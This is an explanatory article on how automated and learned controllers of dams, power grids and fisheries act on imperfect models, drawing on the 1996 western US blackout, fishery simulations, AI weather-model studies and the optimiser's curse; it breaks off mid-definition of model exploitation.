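# Acting on imperfect models in the automated control of large systems: overconfidence, side effects and safeguards

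## How automated controllers use models

In the automated control of a large system, a device or program called a controller steers the system while people supervise. Such controllers exist or have been proposed for power grids, reservoirs and fisheries. A controller reads measurements of the system and chooses actions. To choose well, it needs a model, which is an account of how the system will respond to each action (machine-learning researchers often write "world model"). No model of a river or a continental grid is complete. Model error is the difference between what a model predicts and what the system then does. It usually does little damage, but it occasionally leads a controller to cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

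Engineers have automated grids and dams for generations, mostly with hand-written rules, so most recorded failures in real large systems involve conventional automation. Controllers that learn their behaviour from data are newer, and most of what researchers know about them comes from simulation. Simulated failures are weaker evidence about a real grid than actual blackouts are, but a blackout under hand-written rules may be of little use for understanding a learned controller.

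### The parts of the loop

For example, a reservoir may supply drinking water to a town below it, in a valley that floods. The operator wants to keep the reservoir full for the town, but also wants enough empty space to catch a storm.

A gauge on the dam wall measures the water level with some error, because wind pushes water against the wall and instruments drift. The controller needs to know the state, here the volume of water in the lake, and usually estimates it in two steps. It first predicts today's volume from yesterday's. If the lake held 80 million cubic metres yesterday, and 4 million flowed in and 4 million flowed out, the prediction is 80 million. It then corrects the prediction using the gauge. If the reading corresponds to 82 million, and the designers gave the prediction and the gauge equal weight, the estimate becomes 81 million.

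The model carries the state forward:

volume tomorrow = volume today + inflow − release − evaporation

The water-balance calculation is sound. Most of the error comes from the inflow estimate, because nobody knows exactly how much of the rain on the hills will reach the lake.

The objective is the quantity the controller is built to raise, lower or hold steady, such as a score that drops whenever the town runs short of water. Constraints are limits the controller must respect. For example, the lake can hold 100 units of water, and the river below can carry 10 units a day before it floods the town. The action is the amount of water released today. After the release, the lake's level changes and the gauge gives a new reading, which the controller uses to make its next decision.

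This closed loop makes imperfect models usable. Suppose the model omits a leak of 1 a day. If the controller never read the gauge, its estimate would be 30 too high after a month. With the half-and-half correction above, the estimate settles at about 1 too high. Engineers call it a feedback loop when an action changes the conditions that later actions respond to. The gauge closes one such loop, and others can run through parts of the world that the model omits.

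*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes the same loop formally. The system has a hidden state. The controller picks an action, the state changes according to a true transition rule P*, and the controller receives a partial observation. It uses each observation to update its belief, which assigns a probability to every state the system might be in. The controller has only an approximation of P*. The paper defines a world model as a compressed account of how the physical world changes, made with finite computing resources, so some error is unavoidable under that definition.

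Objectives are also incomplete. *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration* (2026) includes a reservoir test problem with several linked lakes, random rain, and evaporation that rises with the water level. The objective is to keep each lake within a desired range, and it does not count flooding along the river between two lakes. A side effect is a consequence of the controller's actions that its objective does not count.

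### Three designs for one dam

Suppose the lake stands at 80, the town needs 4 a day, and the forecast inflows for the next four days are 4, 4, 30 and 14. (The numbers are invented, in millions of cubic metres, and evaporation is left out.)

The oldest design is a fixed rule. For example, in the flood season the controller releases 4 a day while the lake is at 80, and up to the river's limit of 10 when it is higher. The rule makes no predictions. Any model involved was a mental one, used by the engineer who chose 80 after studying past storms. Anyone can check such a rule, but it cannot respond to a forecast.

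Model predictive control does respond. Each morning the controller uses its model to work out the best sequence of releases over a planning horizon, which is how far ahead it counts the consequences of an action. It carries out only the first release, then measures the lake again the next morning and makes a new plan. Suppose its objective is to keep releases near the 4 that the town needs, with a penalty proportional to the square of the excess. The lake holds 80 and can hold 100, and another 52 is on the way, so with a four-day horizon the controller must release 32. The penalty is smallest when it releases the same amount each day, which is 8.

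| Day | Forecast inflow | Fixed rule: release | Lake at day's end | Predictive control: release | Lake at day's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 80 | 8 | 76 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 80 | 8 | 72 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 8 | 94 |
| 4 | 14 | 14 (4 above the river's limit) | 100 | 8 | 100 |

The fixed rule floods the town, but the predictive controller does not, largely because its horizon is long enough. With a two-day horizon, the same controller releases 4 on the first day and 7 on the second, and on the third it must release 21 over two days through a river that can carry only 20 in that time. A longer horizon takes more computing and relies on forecasts that get worse with distance. Researchers have applied the method to real bodies of water, including a lake in *Hourly operation of a regulated lake via Model Predictive Control* (2022) and Korea's Daecheong reservoir in *Balancing Operators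 Risk Averseness in Model Predictive Control* (2024).

A learned controller is a function, often a neural network, that turns measurements into a release. It is usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries releases in a simulator, receives a score for each outcome, and shifts towards the releases that scored well. After many simulated years of training, it can choose a release without a planning step. It still depends on a model, because errors in the simulator carry over into the controller's decisions.

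*Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test problems for reinforcement learning, includes a dam of this kind, where the controller chooses one release a day to meet daily demand and avoid overflow. A controller trained with proximal policy optimisation, a standard method, beat four simple policies over 13 simulated test episodes. One policy released random amounts, another always released the average of the possible amounts, a third always released the maximum, and the fourth followed a moving average of past demand. As described, none of them uses the lake's level, though even the crude rule above does. The result shows that the controller learned something useful, but it is little evidence of how the controller would compare with a competent operator.

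Planning and training both search for high-scoring actions, and both can find actions that score well only because the model is wrong about them. This failure is called model exploitation.

### Acting as if the best estimate were true

The predictive controller in the table treated its forecast as certain. Control engineers use the term "certainty equivalence" for acting as if the best-estimate model were true. This is optimal in one textbook case, where the system responds linearly, the penalties are quadratic, nothing has a hard limit and the random disturbances average out to zero. The best action under uncertainty is then exactly the best action with every unknown replaced by its average.

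A dam doesn't meet those conditions because its lake can hold only so much water. Suppose the third day's inflow is either 24 or 36, with equal chances. The average is still 30, so the plan still predicts no flood. If 36 arrives, the lake is full that evening, and the next day 14 flows in, only 10 can safely leave, and 4 floods the town. If 24 arrives, there is no flood. The average flood is therefore 2, but a certainty-equivalent controller plans for the average inflow and so treats the expected flood as 0. An alternative, used in *Scenario-based model predictive control of water reservoir systems* (2023), is to plan for several possible inflow sequences at once.

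It also matters whether the spread between 24 and 36 comes from chance or from gaps in knowledge. If the weather could go either way, the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance in the system itself and remains even with the right model. If the storm is certain but nobody has measured how much water the hillside sheds once its soil is soaked, the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from not knowing the right model and more data could reduce it. The odds are fifty-fifty in both cases, but a season of measuring streams would settle only the question about the hillside. Chance errors also tend to cancel over the years, whereas if the hillside sheds more than the model allows, every big storm will bring more water than predicted. The distinction depends partly on what information the controller has. Tomorrow's rain is pure chance to a controller without a weather forecast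 and partly predictable to one that has it.

### What sets large systems apart

A developer who breaks a robot arm can order another, but there is only one Swiss grid. Nobody can push it close to collapse a few hundred times to learn how it behaves there, and the operator's job is to keep it away from those conditions. Developers therefore train controllers on simulators. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), points out that this training depends on good grid models, and lists the current lack of them as a problem in its own right.

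Errors in a model are hard to notice when the system responds slowly. In a fishery, the full effect of a catch limit may not appear until the next generation of fish matures years later, and by then the controller has set several more limits using the same model.

Extreme events are rare, so training data contain few of them. The Shanghai team notes that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in a fixed training set. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* raises the same concern about erratic decisions during a natural disaster. Simulators can make the problem worse. In the linked-lakes problem described earlier, each step's rain is the absolute value of a new, independent draw from a normal distribution. Rain above four standard deviations therefore falls about once in 16,000 steps, and long wet spells occur only by chance. This is fine for comparing algorithms,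 but a controller trained only in that simulator would almost never have encountered the extreme rainfall that dams are built to handle.

A controller could have a perfect model of the wires and still make wrong predictions, because other controllers and people act on the same system and change what they do. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a grid with several operators, giving AI to more and more of them. Past a certain point, the performance of the whole grid began to decline. The operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to interpret these actions and respond. No one has yet tested this on a real grid.

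### The vocabulary of grids

The alternating current in a power grid reverses direction many times a second. The number of full cycles per second is its frequency, which is 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. Large generators spin in step with it. When customers draw more power than the plants feed in, the difference comes out of the energy of the spinning machines, so they slow down and the frequency falls across the whole connected grid. Operators therefore use the frequency to judge whether generation matches consumption.

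Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through equipment. Unlike frequency, it differs from place to place, and if it goes too high or too low, protective devices disconnect the equipment they protect. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, the back-and-forth flow of energy that motors, transformers and long lines store in magnetic and electric fields and return within each cycle. This flow delivers no net energy, but it uses line capacity. Equipment that feeds reactive power into the grid raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so voltage must be managed locally.

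An oscillation is a repeated swing. In a power grid, for example, the generators of one region may run slightly fast while those of another run slightly slow, then the reverse, with power surging back and forth on the lines between them. After t seconds, the size of the swing is roughly A·e^(−σt), where A is its initial size and σ is the damping. With σ at 0.1, the swing shrinks to 37% of its initial size in ten seconds. With σ at −0.1, which is negative damping, it grows to 2.7 times its initial size in that time and keeps growing until something disconnects. A controller can add positive damping with a prompt correction that opposes the swing, but a late correction may push along with the swing and add negative damping.

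If the frequency keeps falling, relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers to bring consumption down to what the remaining plants can supply. This is called load shedding, and in continental Europe it starts at about 49 hertz.

### Where learned controllers give commands, and where they advise

Switzerland has the clearest case of AI issuing commands to a national grid. Swissgrid, which runs the country's high-voltage network, balances generation and consumption with control energy, reserve power that it calls on when either departs from schedule. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, a post on the company's site, describes how an advisory tool became an "Optimizer Autopilot" between January and May 2025. The autopilot forecasts the coming imbalance, picks the cheapest offers and activates them, while operators watch the grid and regularly check the results. The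 advisory version had met with scepticism and was little used, and Swissgrid brought interns into the control room partly to get people to use it. According to the project page for Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, the slower, manually activated reserves are used first and the automatic reserve is kept for critical situations. The evidence that the system works comes from Swissgrid itself, and neither account gives error rates.

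Other automated systems issue smaller commands or combine commands with advice. Stewart and colleagues cite the American utility Entergy Louisiana, whose system reroutes power automatically and identifies failing transformers for replacement. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages. Learned controllers adjust heating and cooling in buildings, including data centres. In a RAND model of one bitterly cold European week, these building controllers more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%.

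Elsewhere, the tools mostly give operators advice. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines at TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, while control-room staff make the decisions. LF Energy (2026), an open-source software group, presented a reinforcement-learning tool that supports operators' decisions just after a line or plant fails. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from NLR, an American national laboratory, describes a research chatbot that gives operators recommendations that draw on grid simulations. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding more tools to support operators in real time.

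Britain's system operator, NESO, reviewed software that chooses which switches to open or close to route power around a bottleneck. This class of software is broader than learned controllers. NESO found such tools partly developed and in operation at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, where they support control rooms. It estimated that full automation would cost £50–100 million over several years. Stewart and colleagues, surveying the American sector, write that utilities are still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation. The learned dam controller in *Gym4ReaL* runs only in simulation.

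Regulators are only beginning to track how utilities use AI. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (WXXI News, 2026) lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service among the uses. In October 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quoted an expert's view that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why.

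## Wrong models that pass their tests

Designers usually test a model before using it in a controller. They run it on past conditions, compare its predictions with what the system did, and adjust it until the two agree. A model can pass this test and still be badly wrong about the conditions in which the controller's choices matter most.

### How a model can be wrong

Suppose the designers of the dam controller assume that 40% of the rain on the hills reaches the lake, when the true share is 50%. The form of the model is right, but one number in it, a parameter, is wrong. This error is fairly easy to find because the lake gains more water than predicted after every shower, and a season of readings is enough to correct the number.

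A missing part is harder to find, because a wrong parameter can hide it. For example, the model leaves out the dam's leak of 1 a day. An engineer who sees the lake losing too much water may raise the evaporation figure by 1, and the model then fits the record. But if the leak is halfway up the wall, it stops when a drought lowers the water below that point, while the model keeps subtracting the extra 1 a day.

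A model may also be accurate wherever anyone has tested it and fail elsewhere. Suppose a hillside sheds 40% of the rain until a storm has brought 50 millimetres, after which the soil is soaked and sheds 90% of the rest. A model that assumes 40% runoff is exactly right for any storm up to 50 millimetres, but for a storm of 150 millimetres it predicts 60 millimetres of runoff when the actual figure is 110.

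Years of ordinary data would not expose that last error, because both rules fit small storms equally well. Similarly, nobody can estimate the effect of very low voltage on a grid from records in which the voltage never fell. Records of a normal day also don't show how differently much equipment behaves at its limits, where relays disconnect lines, motors stall, and generators stop supporting the voltage.

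Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal agency that runs much of the transmission network in the Pacific Northwest, has tested models of power plants against recordings of real disturbances. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (Silverstein, Kosterev and colleagues, 2014) reports that, in BPA's experience, 60 to 70% of the models supplied by plant owners did not accurately predict what the plants did. Engineers can also take a plant off line to test it, but these tests cost money, may happen only every five years, and may not include the extreme conditions that the plant will eventually face.

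### The blackout of 10 August 1996

A single grid connects western Canada with California and the American south-west. In 1996 its members planned with a shared computer model, built from data each utility supplied, and relied on simulations to decide how much power the main lines could safely carry. Power went from the Pacific Northwest to California over a group of alternating-current lines, the California–Oregon Intertie, and a 1,361-kilometre direct-current line from Celilo in the north to Sylmar near Los Angeles.

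*Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) reconstructs what happened on that hot Saturday. Both routes were carrying a lot of power south. Generators on the lower Columbia River normally support the voltage on both routes, but measures to protect migrating fish had limited how many could run. Two major lines were already out of service, and maintenance on a transformer had removed more voltage support.

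At about 15:42 a 500-kilovolt line sagged close to a tree, flashed over and disconnected. The 1,300 megawatts it had carried moved to other lines, loading some of them to 115% of their thermal rating. The grid held for five minutes, with low voltages along the lower Columbia. Then a relay failed and disconnected a smaller line, an overloaded line sagged into a tree, and at 15:47:37 the thirteen generators at the McNary dam began to trip one after another because their protection equipment malfunctioned. Power started to surge between north and south about once every four seconds.

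Losing McNary also lowered the frequency and reduced the flow to California. Automatic generation control, a conventional controller, adjusts the output of selected plants to return the frequency and the power exchanged with neighbouring areas to schedule. It raised output at the Grand Coulee, Chief Joseph and John Day dams. Most of the increase came from the upper Columbia, farther from California than McNary, so the replacement power had to cross lines that were already under stress, and the voltage fell further. The controller worked as designed, but its objective did not include the strain on those lines.

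The direct-current line made things worse in the last half-minute. Its controls normally hold its power constant. As the voltage at Celilo sank, some of the converters there, which turn alternating current into direct current, reached their limits at the bottom of each swing and regained control at the top, and the line's power began to swing too. At 15:48:52, 75 seconds after the first McNary generator tripped, the lines to California disconnected. The grid broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost 30,390 megawatts of supply.

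Engineers often express damping as a percentage called the damping ratio, which determines how the size of each swing compares with the one before. Kosterev and colleagues measured a ratio near zero when the swings began. After automatic generation control had raised output, the ratio was −2.66%, which makes each swing about 18% larger than the last. In the final seconds it was −7.62%, which makes each swing about 60% larger.

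In a simulation of the same sequence of events with the standard model, the swings died away and the grid survived. Engineers at Powertech Labs, a Canadian company, put the standard model's damping at 8.1%, which makes each swing about 40% smaller than the last. The voltage did not sag, and the direct-current line held its power steady. Unlike the real flow to California, the simulated flow did not climb, because the model contained no automatic generation control. The simulated frequency dip after the loss of McNary was only 60% of the real one.

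Kosterev and colleagues needed five changes before the simulation resembled the recordings.

| Part of the grid | Standard model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-current line | Two terminals and simplified controls | Four terminals, with the controls that changed mode during the event |
| Automatic generation control | Absent | Acts at Grand Coulee, Chief Joseph and John Day |
| Large steam plants | Raise output soon after the frequency falls | Do not respond, since many take minutes to do so |
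| Lower Columbia plants | Plant-level voltage controls left out | Controls and limiters restrict the reactive power each plant supplies |
| Customers' demand in the Northwest and Canada | Draws a constant current whatever the voltage | A mix that includes motors, for air conditioning and irrigation |

Two of these were parts missing from the model. The model also included a helpful response that the real steam plants did not have, and removing it brought the simulated frequency very close to the recorded one. With all five changes, the simulated grid became unstable, as the real one had. Its damping just before the break-up was −6.35%, against the recorded −7.62%.

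Some engineers knew about the standard model's errors before the blackout. *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events* (Hauer and Dagle, 1999) describes a working group that had compared the model with recordings for years. The group had reported that swings between Canada and California sometimes had much less damping than the model predicted, and that the model exaggerated the danger from a faster oscillation further south, which most engineers were watching. Damping below 4% signals danger. On the day of the blackout, damping of the Canada–California swing was 8.4% in the morning, 3.7% after a line tripped at 14:52, and 3.5% after the 15:42 failure. BPA's control centre was receiving the measurements, but the prototype software that could have recognised the pattern was not yet installed there.

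### How far to trust a model fitted to one event

After the blackout, utilities cut the limit on the California–Oregon Intertie from 4,800 to 3,200 megawatts and on the direct-current line from 3,100 to 2,000. *Power System Model Validation* (2010), a white paper from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, records that a successful reconstruction of the event was a main condition for lifting the limits. Reconstructing the starting conditions took nearly a year, and the rest took another six months.

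The revised model's good fit is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it looks. After the first four changes, the simulation still had more damping than the real grid, so Kosterev and colleagues altered the description of customers' demand to make the two match. Because nobody had measured how many air conditioners and pumps were running, this adjustment could have compensated for errors elsewhere in the model, as the evaporation figure did for the leaking dam.

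In a discussion printed with the paper, Morison, Yirga and Kundur of Powertech Labs explained that they had reproduced the growing swings with another model, which had no motors and instead assumed that more of the demand draws the same power whatever the voltage. They thought the direct-current line and automatic generation control affected the swings but were not the fundamental cause. Their simulation stayed stable after they retuned the stabilisers (generator controls that damp swings) at just three plants in southern California. Kosterev and colleagues found that extra capacitors in the Northwest would have prevented the blackout, while the Powertech engineers thought the grid would have failed even with much healthier voltages. A utility with money for only one remedy would have chosen differently depending on which model it used.

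Kosterev and colleagues answered that the rival model fitted for the wrong reasons. Its assumption about demand ignored what customers were probably running on a hot Saturday, and its developers had raised a limit in their simplified direct-current line from 5 to 9 degrees, with no physical basis, to get the right behaviour. The objection is reasonable, and physical realism is a good way to choose between models that fit equally well, but it did not settle the matter. Hauer and Dagle noted that channels on the recorder used for part of BPA's argument could be out of step by up to half a second, enough to produce timing differences close to those the argument relied on. They called the role of the direct-current line an open issue. They also recalled a 1977 test of the same grid for which engineers found two sets of parameters that matched equally well, one of them physically unrealistic.

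Engineers later set the share of motors in the model so that it matched both the 1996 blackout and a poorly damped oscillation on 4 August 2000. The result was good enough to use for limits on north–south swings, and its users labelled it "interim". When a short circuit briefly lowers the voltage in a hot city, residential air conditioners can stall, and the voltage may stay low for many seconds. The interim model wrongly predicted that the voltage would recover at once, because the kind of motor it included did not stall in the simulation as the real ones did.

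A model tuned to one event can be trusted mainly for events with the same mechanism. NERC recommends matching models to many disturbances under varied conditions. BPA did this for the Columbia nuclear plant, building the model from four disturbances and then checking and recalibrating it against ten later ones. The later events were a real test because they were not used in the first fit, though possibly none was as severe as the August 1996 event.

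### When the better forecast gives the worse decision

Grid engineers could expect a model that matched the recordings more closely to lead to better decisions. That is usually true, but Boettiger (2022), in *The Forecast Trap*, simulated fisheries in which it is false. Because the fisheries were simulated, he knew their true dynamics and could manage the same fishery under different models.

His first fishery has five species: striped bass, cormorants, and three competing kinds of herring that both eat. The manager can count the bass and cormorants but not the herring, and must choose fixed levels of fishing for bass and herring. Half the score depends on the cormorants, and a quarter each on the bass and herring catches. Model A treats the herring as one species but otherwise gets the food web right. Model B also merges the herring, but it leaves out the link between herring and bass and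 oversimplifies the one between herring and cormorants.

Model A forecast the bass and cormorant populations accurately, but the fishing levels optimized with it drove both steadily down and achieved 38% of the best possible score. Model B overestimated the bass and underestimated the cormorants, and the outcomes fell well outside its predicted range, but the fishing levels optimized with it achieved nearly the maximum score.

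A second, simpler fishery shows why. One species grows each year by an amount that depends on how many fish remain, and the manager sets the catch. If future catches count as much as present ones, the best policy is to hold the stock at the size where it grows fastest and take the surplus. The manager therefore needs to know only that size and can be wrong about everything else.

For example, suppose an unfished stock levels off at 100 fish and its true yearly growth is 0.4 × stock × (1 − stock/100). Growth is greatest at a stock of 50, where it is 10 fish a year. A model that halves the growth at every stock size predicts only 5 new fish there, but its peak is also at 50. A manager who follows it keeps 50 fish, takes any excess, and catches 10 a year, the most the stock can sustain.

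Another model has growth of 0.56 × stock × (1 − stock/60), which peaks at a stock of 30. The manager fishes the stock down to 30 and keeps it there. The model predicts growth of 8.4 at that size, which is also the true growth, so the forecast is perfect every year. A much larger stock would yield a bigger catch, but nothing in the data suggests a mistake, because the policy keeps the stock at the one size where the model is right. A year or two at a stock of 50 would reveal the error, but a manager following the model would never let the stock grow that large.

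Boettiger's own version is more demanding. His more accurate model forecast both unfished and fished stocks better, over 100 simulated runs of 100 years each. He scored the forecasts with a proper scoring rule, under which no forecast can score better on average than one from the true model. This protects against picking a model that merely fits old data, but the best-scoring of several wrong models may still not lead to the best action.

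Learning from new data made the manager's results worse. Boettiger started a manager with 99% belief in the model that gave bad forecasts but led to good decisions. After a single update, the belief had moved almost entirely to the model with good forecasts, and the fishery declined. He put the value of learning at −58% relative to using the first model alone. With 42 candidate models it was −32%, so a wider choice of models reduced the loss but did not remove it.

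It is unknown how often this happens in real fisheries. Boettiger says no collection of such examples can establish that, and that managers rarely choose policies on forecast skill alone. If the candidate models had included one close enough to the truth, enough data would have identified it. He expects the trap to be more common in complex systems that managers can only partly observe, where no candidate is that close. One way out is to try an action that none of the models recommends, such as a lower quota, and see whether the forecasts still hold. In a fishery that may mean losing a few seasons' catch, but the equivalent experiment on a power grid could cause a blackout.

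### AI weather models and storms they have not seen

Controllers of dams and power grids need weather forecasts. Models trained on past weather now compete with older models that calculate the atmosphere's motion from physical equations. The trained models have excellent average accuracy, but that is a poor guide to how well they forecast the rare storms a flood controller must handle.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. The full data were a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015, and they trained one version on all of it. For the second version, they deleted every sample with very low air pressure anywhere in the tropics, which removed roughly the Category 3 to 5 cyclones. For the third,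 they deleted the same amount of data, a quarter, at random but kept the strong storms. For the last two, they deleted the strong storms of only one ocean basin, the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained each version five times, making 25 models, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

The version trained without strong storms matched the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, but it failed to predict how strong those cyclones would be. Once a forecast storm passed the highest intensity in the training data, its strengthening slowed sharply. If the forecast began with an already strong storm, the model predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm in 2023, every forecast from this version started with weakening, and the predicted storm stayed at moderate strength. Removing a random quarter of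 the training data did not cause these errors. An evaluator using only global scores would have had no reason to prefer one version to another.

This is a controlled experiment on one model, FourCastNet, which was trained to issue a single forecast. Later studies of real extremes disagree, partly about how to score forecasts. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models are worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, while Olivetti and Messori found AI models marginally better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used a different scoring method and found that the AI models GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings.

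Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, attribute the earlier bad results to comparisons between single forecasts that aim at different quantities. They compared models that forecast a range of possible outcomes and found that the AI models beat the leading European physics-based system on heat over land, including record-breaking heat, in every region and at every lead time they considered.

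The newer models predict a cyclone's position better than its intensity. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues tested three of them on 178 cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). The best, FGN, located storms more accurately than the European system for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare, but the peak winds it predicted were still too weak. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon paths better than physics-based models overall, but worse for the few typhoons that turned suddenly.

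Better training data seem to improve forecasts of cyclone intensity. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, an AI system trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data. Its intensity forecasts were more accurate than those of a specialised regional model, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have used it since it began running live in June 2025.

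These successes are consistent with the missing-storms experiment, because a storm can break every record in one place and still resemble storms from elsewhere in the training data. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the versions trained without one basin's strong cyclones kept some skill there, apparently because they had learned from the other basins. Strong storms outside the tropics, which have equally low pressure but a different physical mechanism, did not help.

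The rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024 was a natural test of the same idea. Averaged over an area around the city, it reached 60 millimetres in 12 hours, while the most in the training data for that area was 33. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI models GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. FuXi got the timing right but predicted less than 33. The training data included comparable or heavier rain from the same type of storm in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Sun and colleagues concluded that the models had transferred what they learned from those storms, and found no evidence that they had extrapolated from weaker rain in Dubai. They did not retrain the models without those storms, which would have been the decisive test but a very expensive one.

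A weather model can apply what it learns about storms in one place to another, because its training data cover the whole globe and the same kinds of storm occur in many places. A model of a power grid can learn much less from other grids, since no other grid has the same lines, plants and controls.

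## Optimising against a flawed model

A controller compares many actions and takes the one that its model rates highest. That action may be good or merely overrated. A wider search finds more good actions but also more overrated ones, so a model that is accurate on average can still overrate the action the controller picks.

### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes how decisions based on estimates tend to favour options whose value has been overestimated. Suppose an analyst estimates the values of three options, each worth zero. The estimates are right on average, with a standard error of 1, and the analyst picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, although the option is worth nothing. The other two estimates are too low on average, but they do not offset the error because the analyst does not act on them.

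The overrating grows with the number of options. It is about 1.5 with 10 options, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000.

The proof compares the option with the highest estimate, called the winner, with the truly best option. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is at most as high. So the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own. Because the estimates are right on average, the best option's excess averages zero, so the winner's averages zero or more. When all the estimates are equally noisy, picking the highest is still sensible, but it is a mistake to expect the option to be worth as much as its estimate.

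Overrating is greatest when the options are equally good. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the analyst finds the best option 73% of the time and overrates the choice by 0.54 on average. If they are −3, 0 and 3, the average overrating is 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their paper, which originally gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error. Errors that the options share also do less harm. If a dam's model overstates next week's rain, it misjudges every release plan in a similar way and may still rank the plans correctly.

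### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to mix each estimate with what the analyst knew beforehand. Suppose the true values of such options vary around an average m with variance τ², and the estimates have noise of variance σ². The Bayesian correction is:

corrected estimate = m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − m)

With m at 0 and both variances at 1, the correction halves every estimate. The highest of 10 raw estimates then averages 2.2. Its corrected value averages 1.1, which matches the average true value of the chosen option. If the options are all equally good, τ² is 0 and the correction moves every estimate to m.

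The correction can also change which option ranks highest. Suppose a dam's controller rates an untried release schedule at 3, with a noise variance of 4, and a familiar one at 1.5, with a noise variance of 0.25. With m at 0 and τ² at 1 as before, the untried schedule's rating drops to 0.6 and the familiar one's only to 1.2, so the familiar schedule now ranks higher.

All of this depends on knowing m and τ². *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), an essay on Smith and Winkler's result, points out that the proof assumes the analyst's prior matches the true spread of values. An analyst who sets τ² at 99 when the options are equal in value removes only 1% of the error. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the probabilities are supposed to come from. An operator with decades of ordinary releases on record can estimate them fairly well, but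 nobody has a comparable record of a grid near collapse.

Another remedy is to choose an option with one set of estimates and evaluate it with a second, independent set. Because the second set played no part in the choice, it doesn't overstate the value of the chosen option if its estimates are right on average. This fails when both sets come from the same kind of flawed model. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated placing refugees in cities with limited places to get as many people as possible into work. They built the simulation so that no placement policy could beat a random one. The usual method uses a model to estimate, from past records, each person's chance of finding work in each city, then picks the best placement and scores it with the model's own estimates. In the simulation, this method produced estimated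 gains of around 60%. The gains claimed in published studies of real refugee placement were 22 to 75%.

Bastani and colleagues showed that false gains can appear even when the model predicts new cases accurately and the analyst splits the data. The new cases were placed in the same way as the old ones, but the optimised policy chooses placements for which there are few records, and two models built in the same way can be wrong about those placements in the same direction. The published gains may still be real. One of the earlier research teams has begun to estimate them without a model, and its first results look promising.

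Researchers often measure a policy's gain with the same model they used to choose it. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from policies chosen with a model. In 53 of them, the researchers also measured the gain with a model, and in 35 it was the same model. A utility does the same when it trains a controller in a simulator and reports the savings measured in that simulator.

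### From one choice to a sequence

A controller chooses among many possible sequences of actions. If a dam's operator can pick one of 10 releases each day, there are 10,000 plans for four days and 10 billion for ten. The scores all come from one model, so they are far from independent, and Smith and Winkler's figures don't apply directly.

Sequences of actions are more dangerous than single choices partly because errors add up. If the real system has a 1% chance of leaving the predicted path at each step, it has about a 90% chance of staying on the path for 10 steps but only a 37% chance for 100. Once it leaves, the model is making predictions from a state that the system isn't in.

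A sequence of actions can also take the system into unfamiliar states. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes this for planners that improve a whole action sequence step by step, using the model's gradients. Nothing keeps the planner close to the training data, so it drifts into states that are rare or absent there, where the model's predictions are worst. A model with small errors on recorded data may therefore have large errors on the plans the controller chooses.

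### When a model ranks two policies the wrong way round

Overrating does no harm if the controller still makes the right choice. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines model exploitation by ranking. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value under a model is the total reward it would earn on average if the model were right, with later rewards counting for less. Two models are exploitable if, for some pair of policies A and B:

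value of A > value of B under one model, and value of B > value of A under the other

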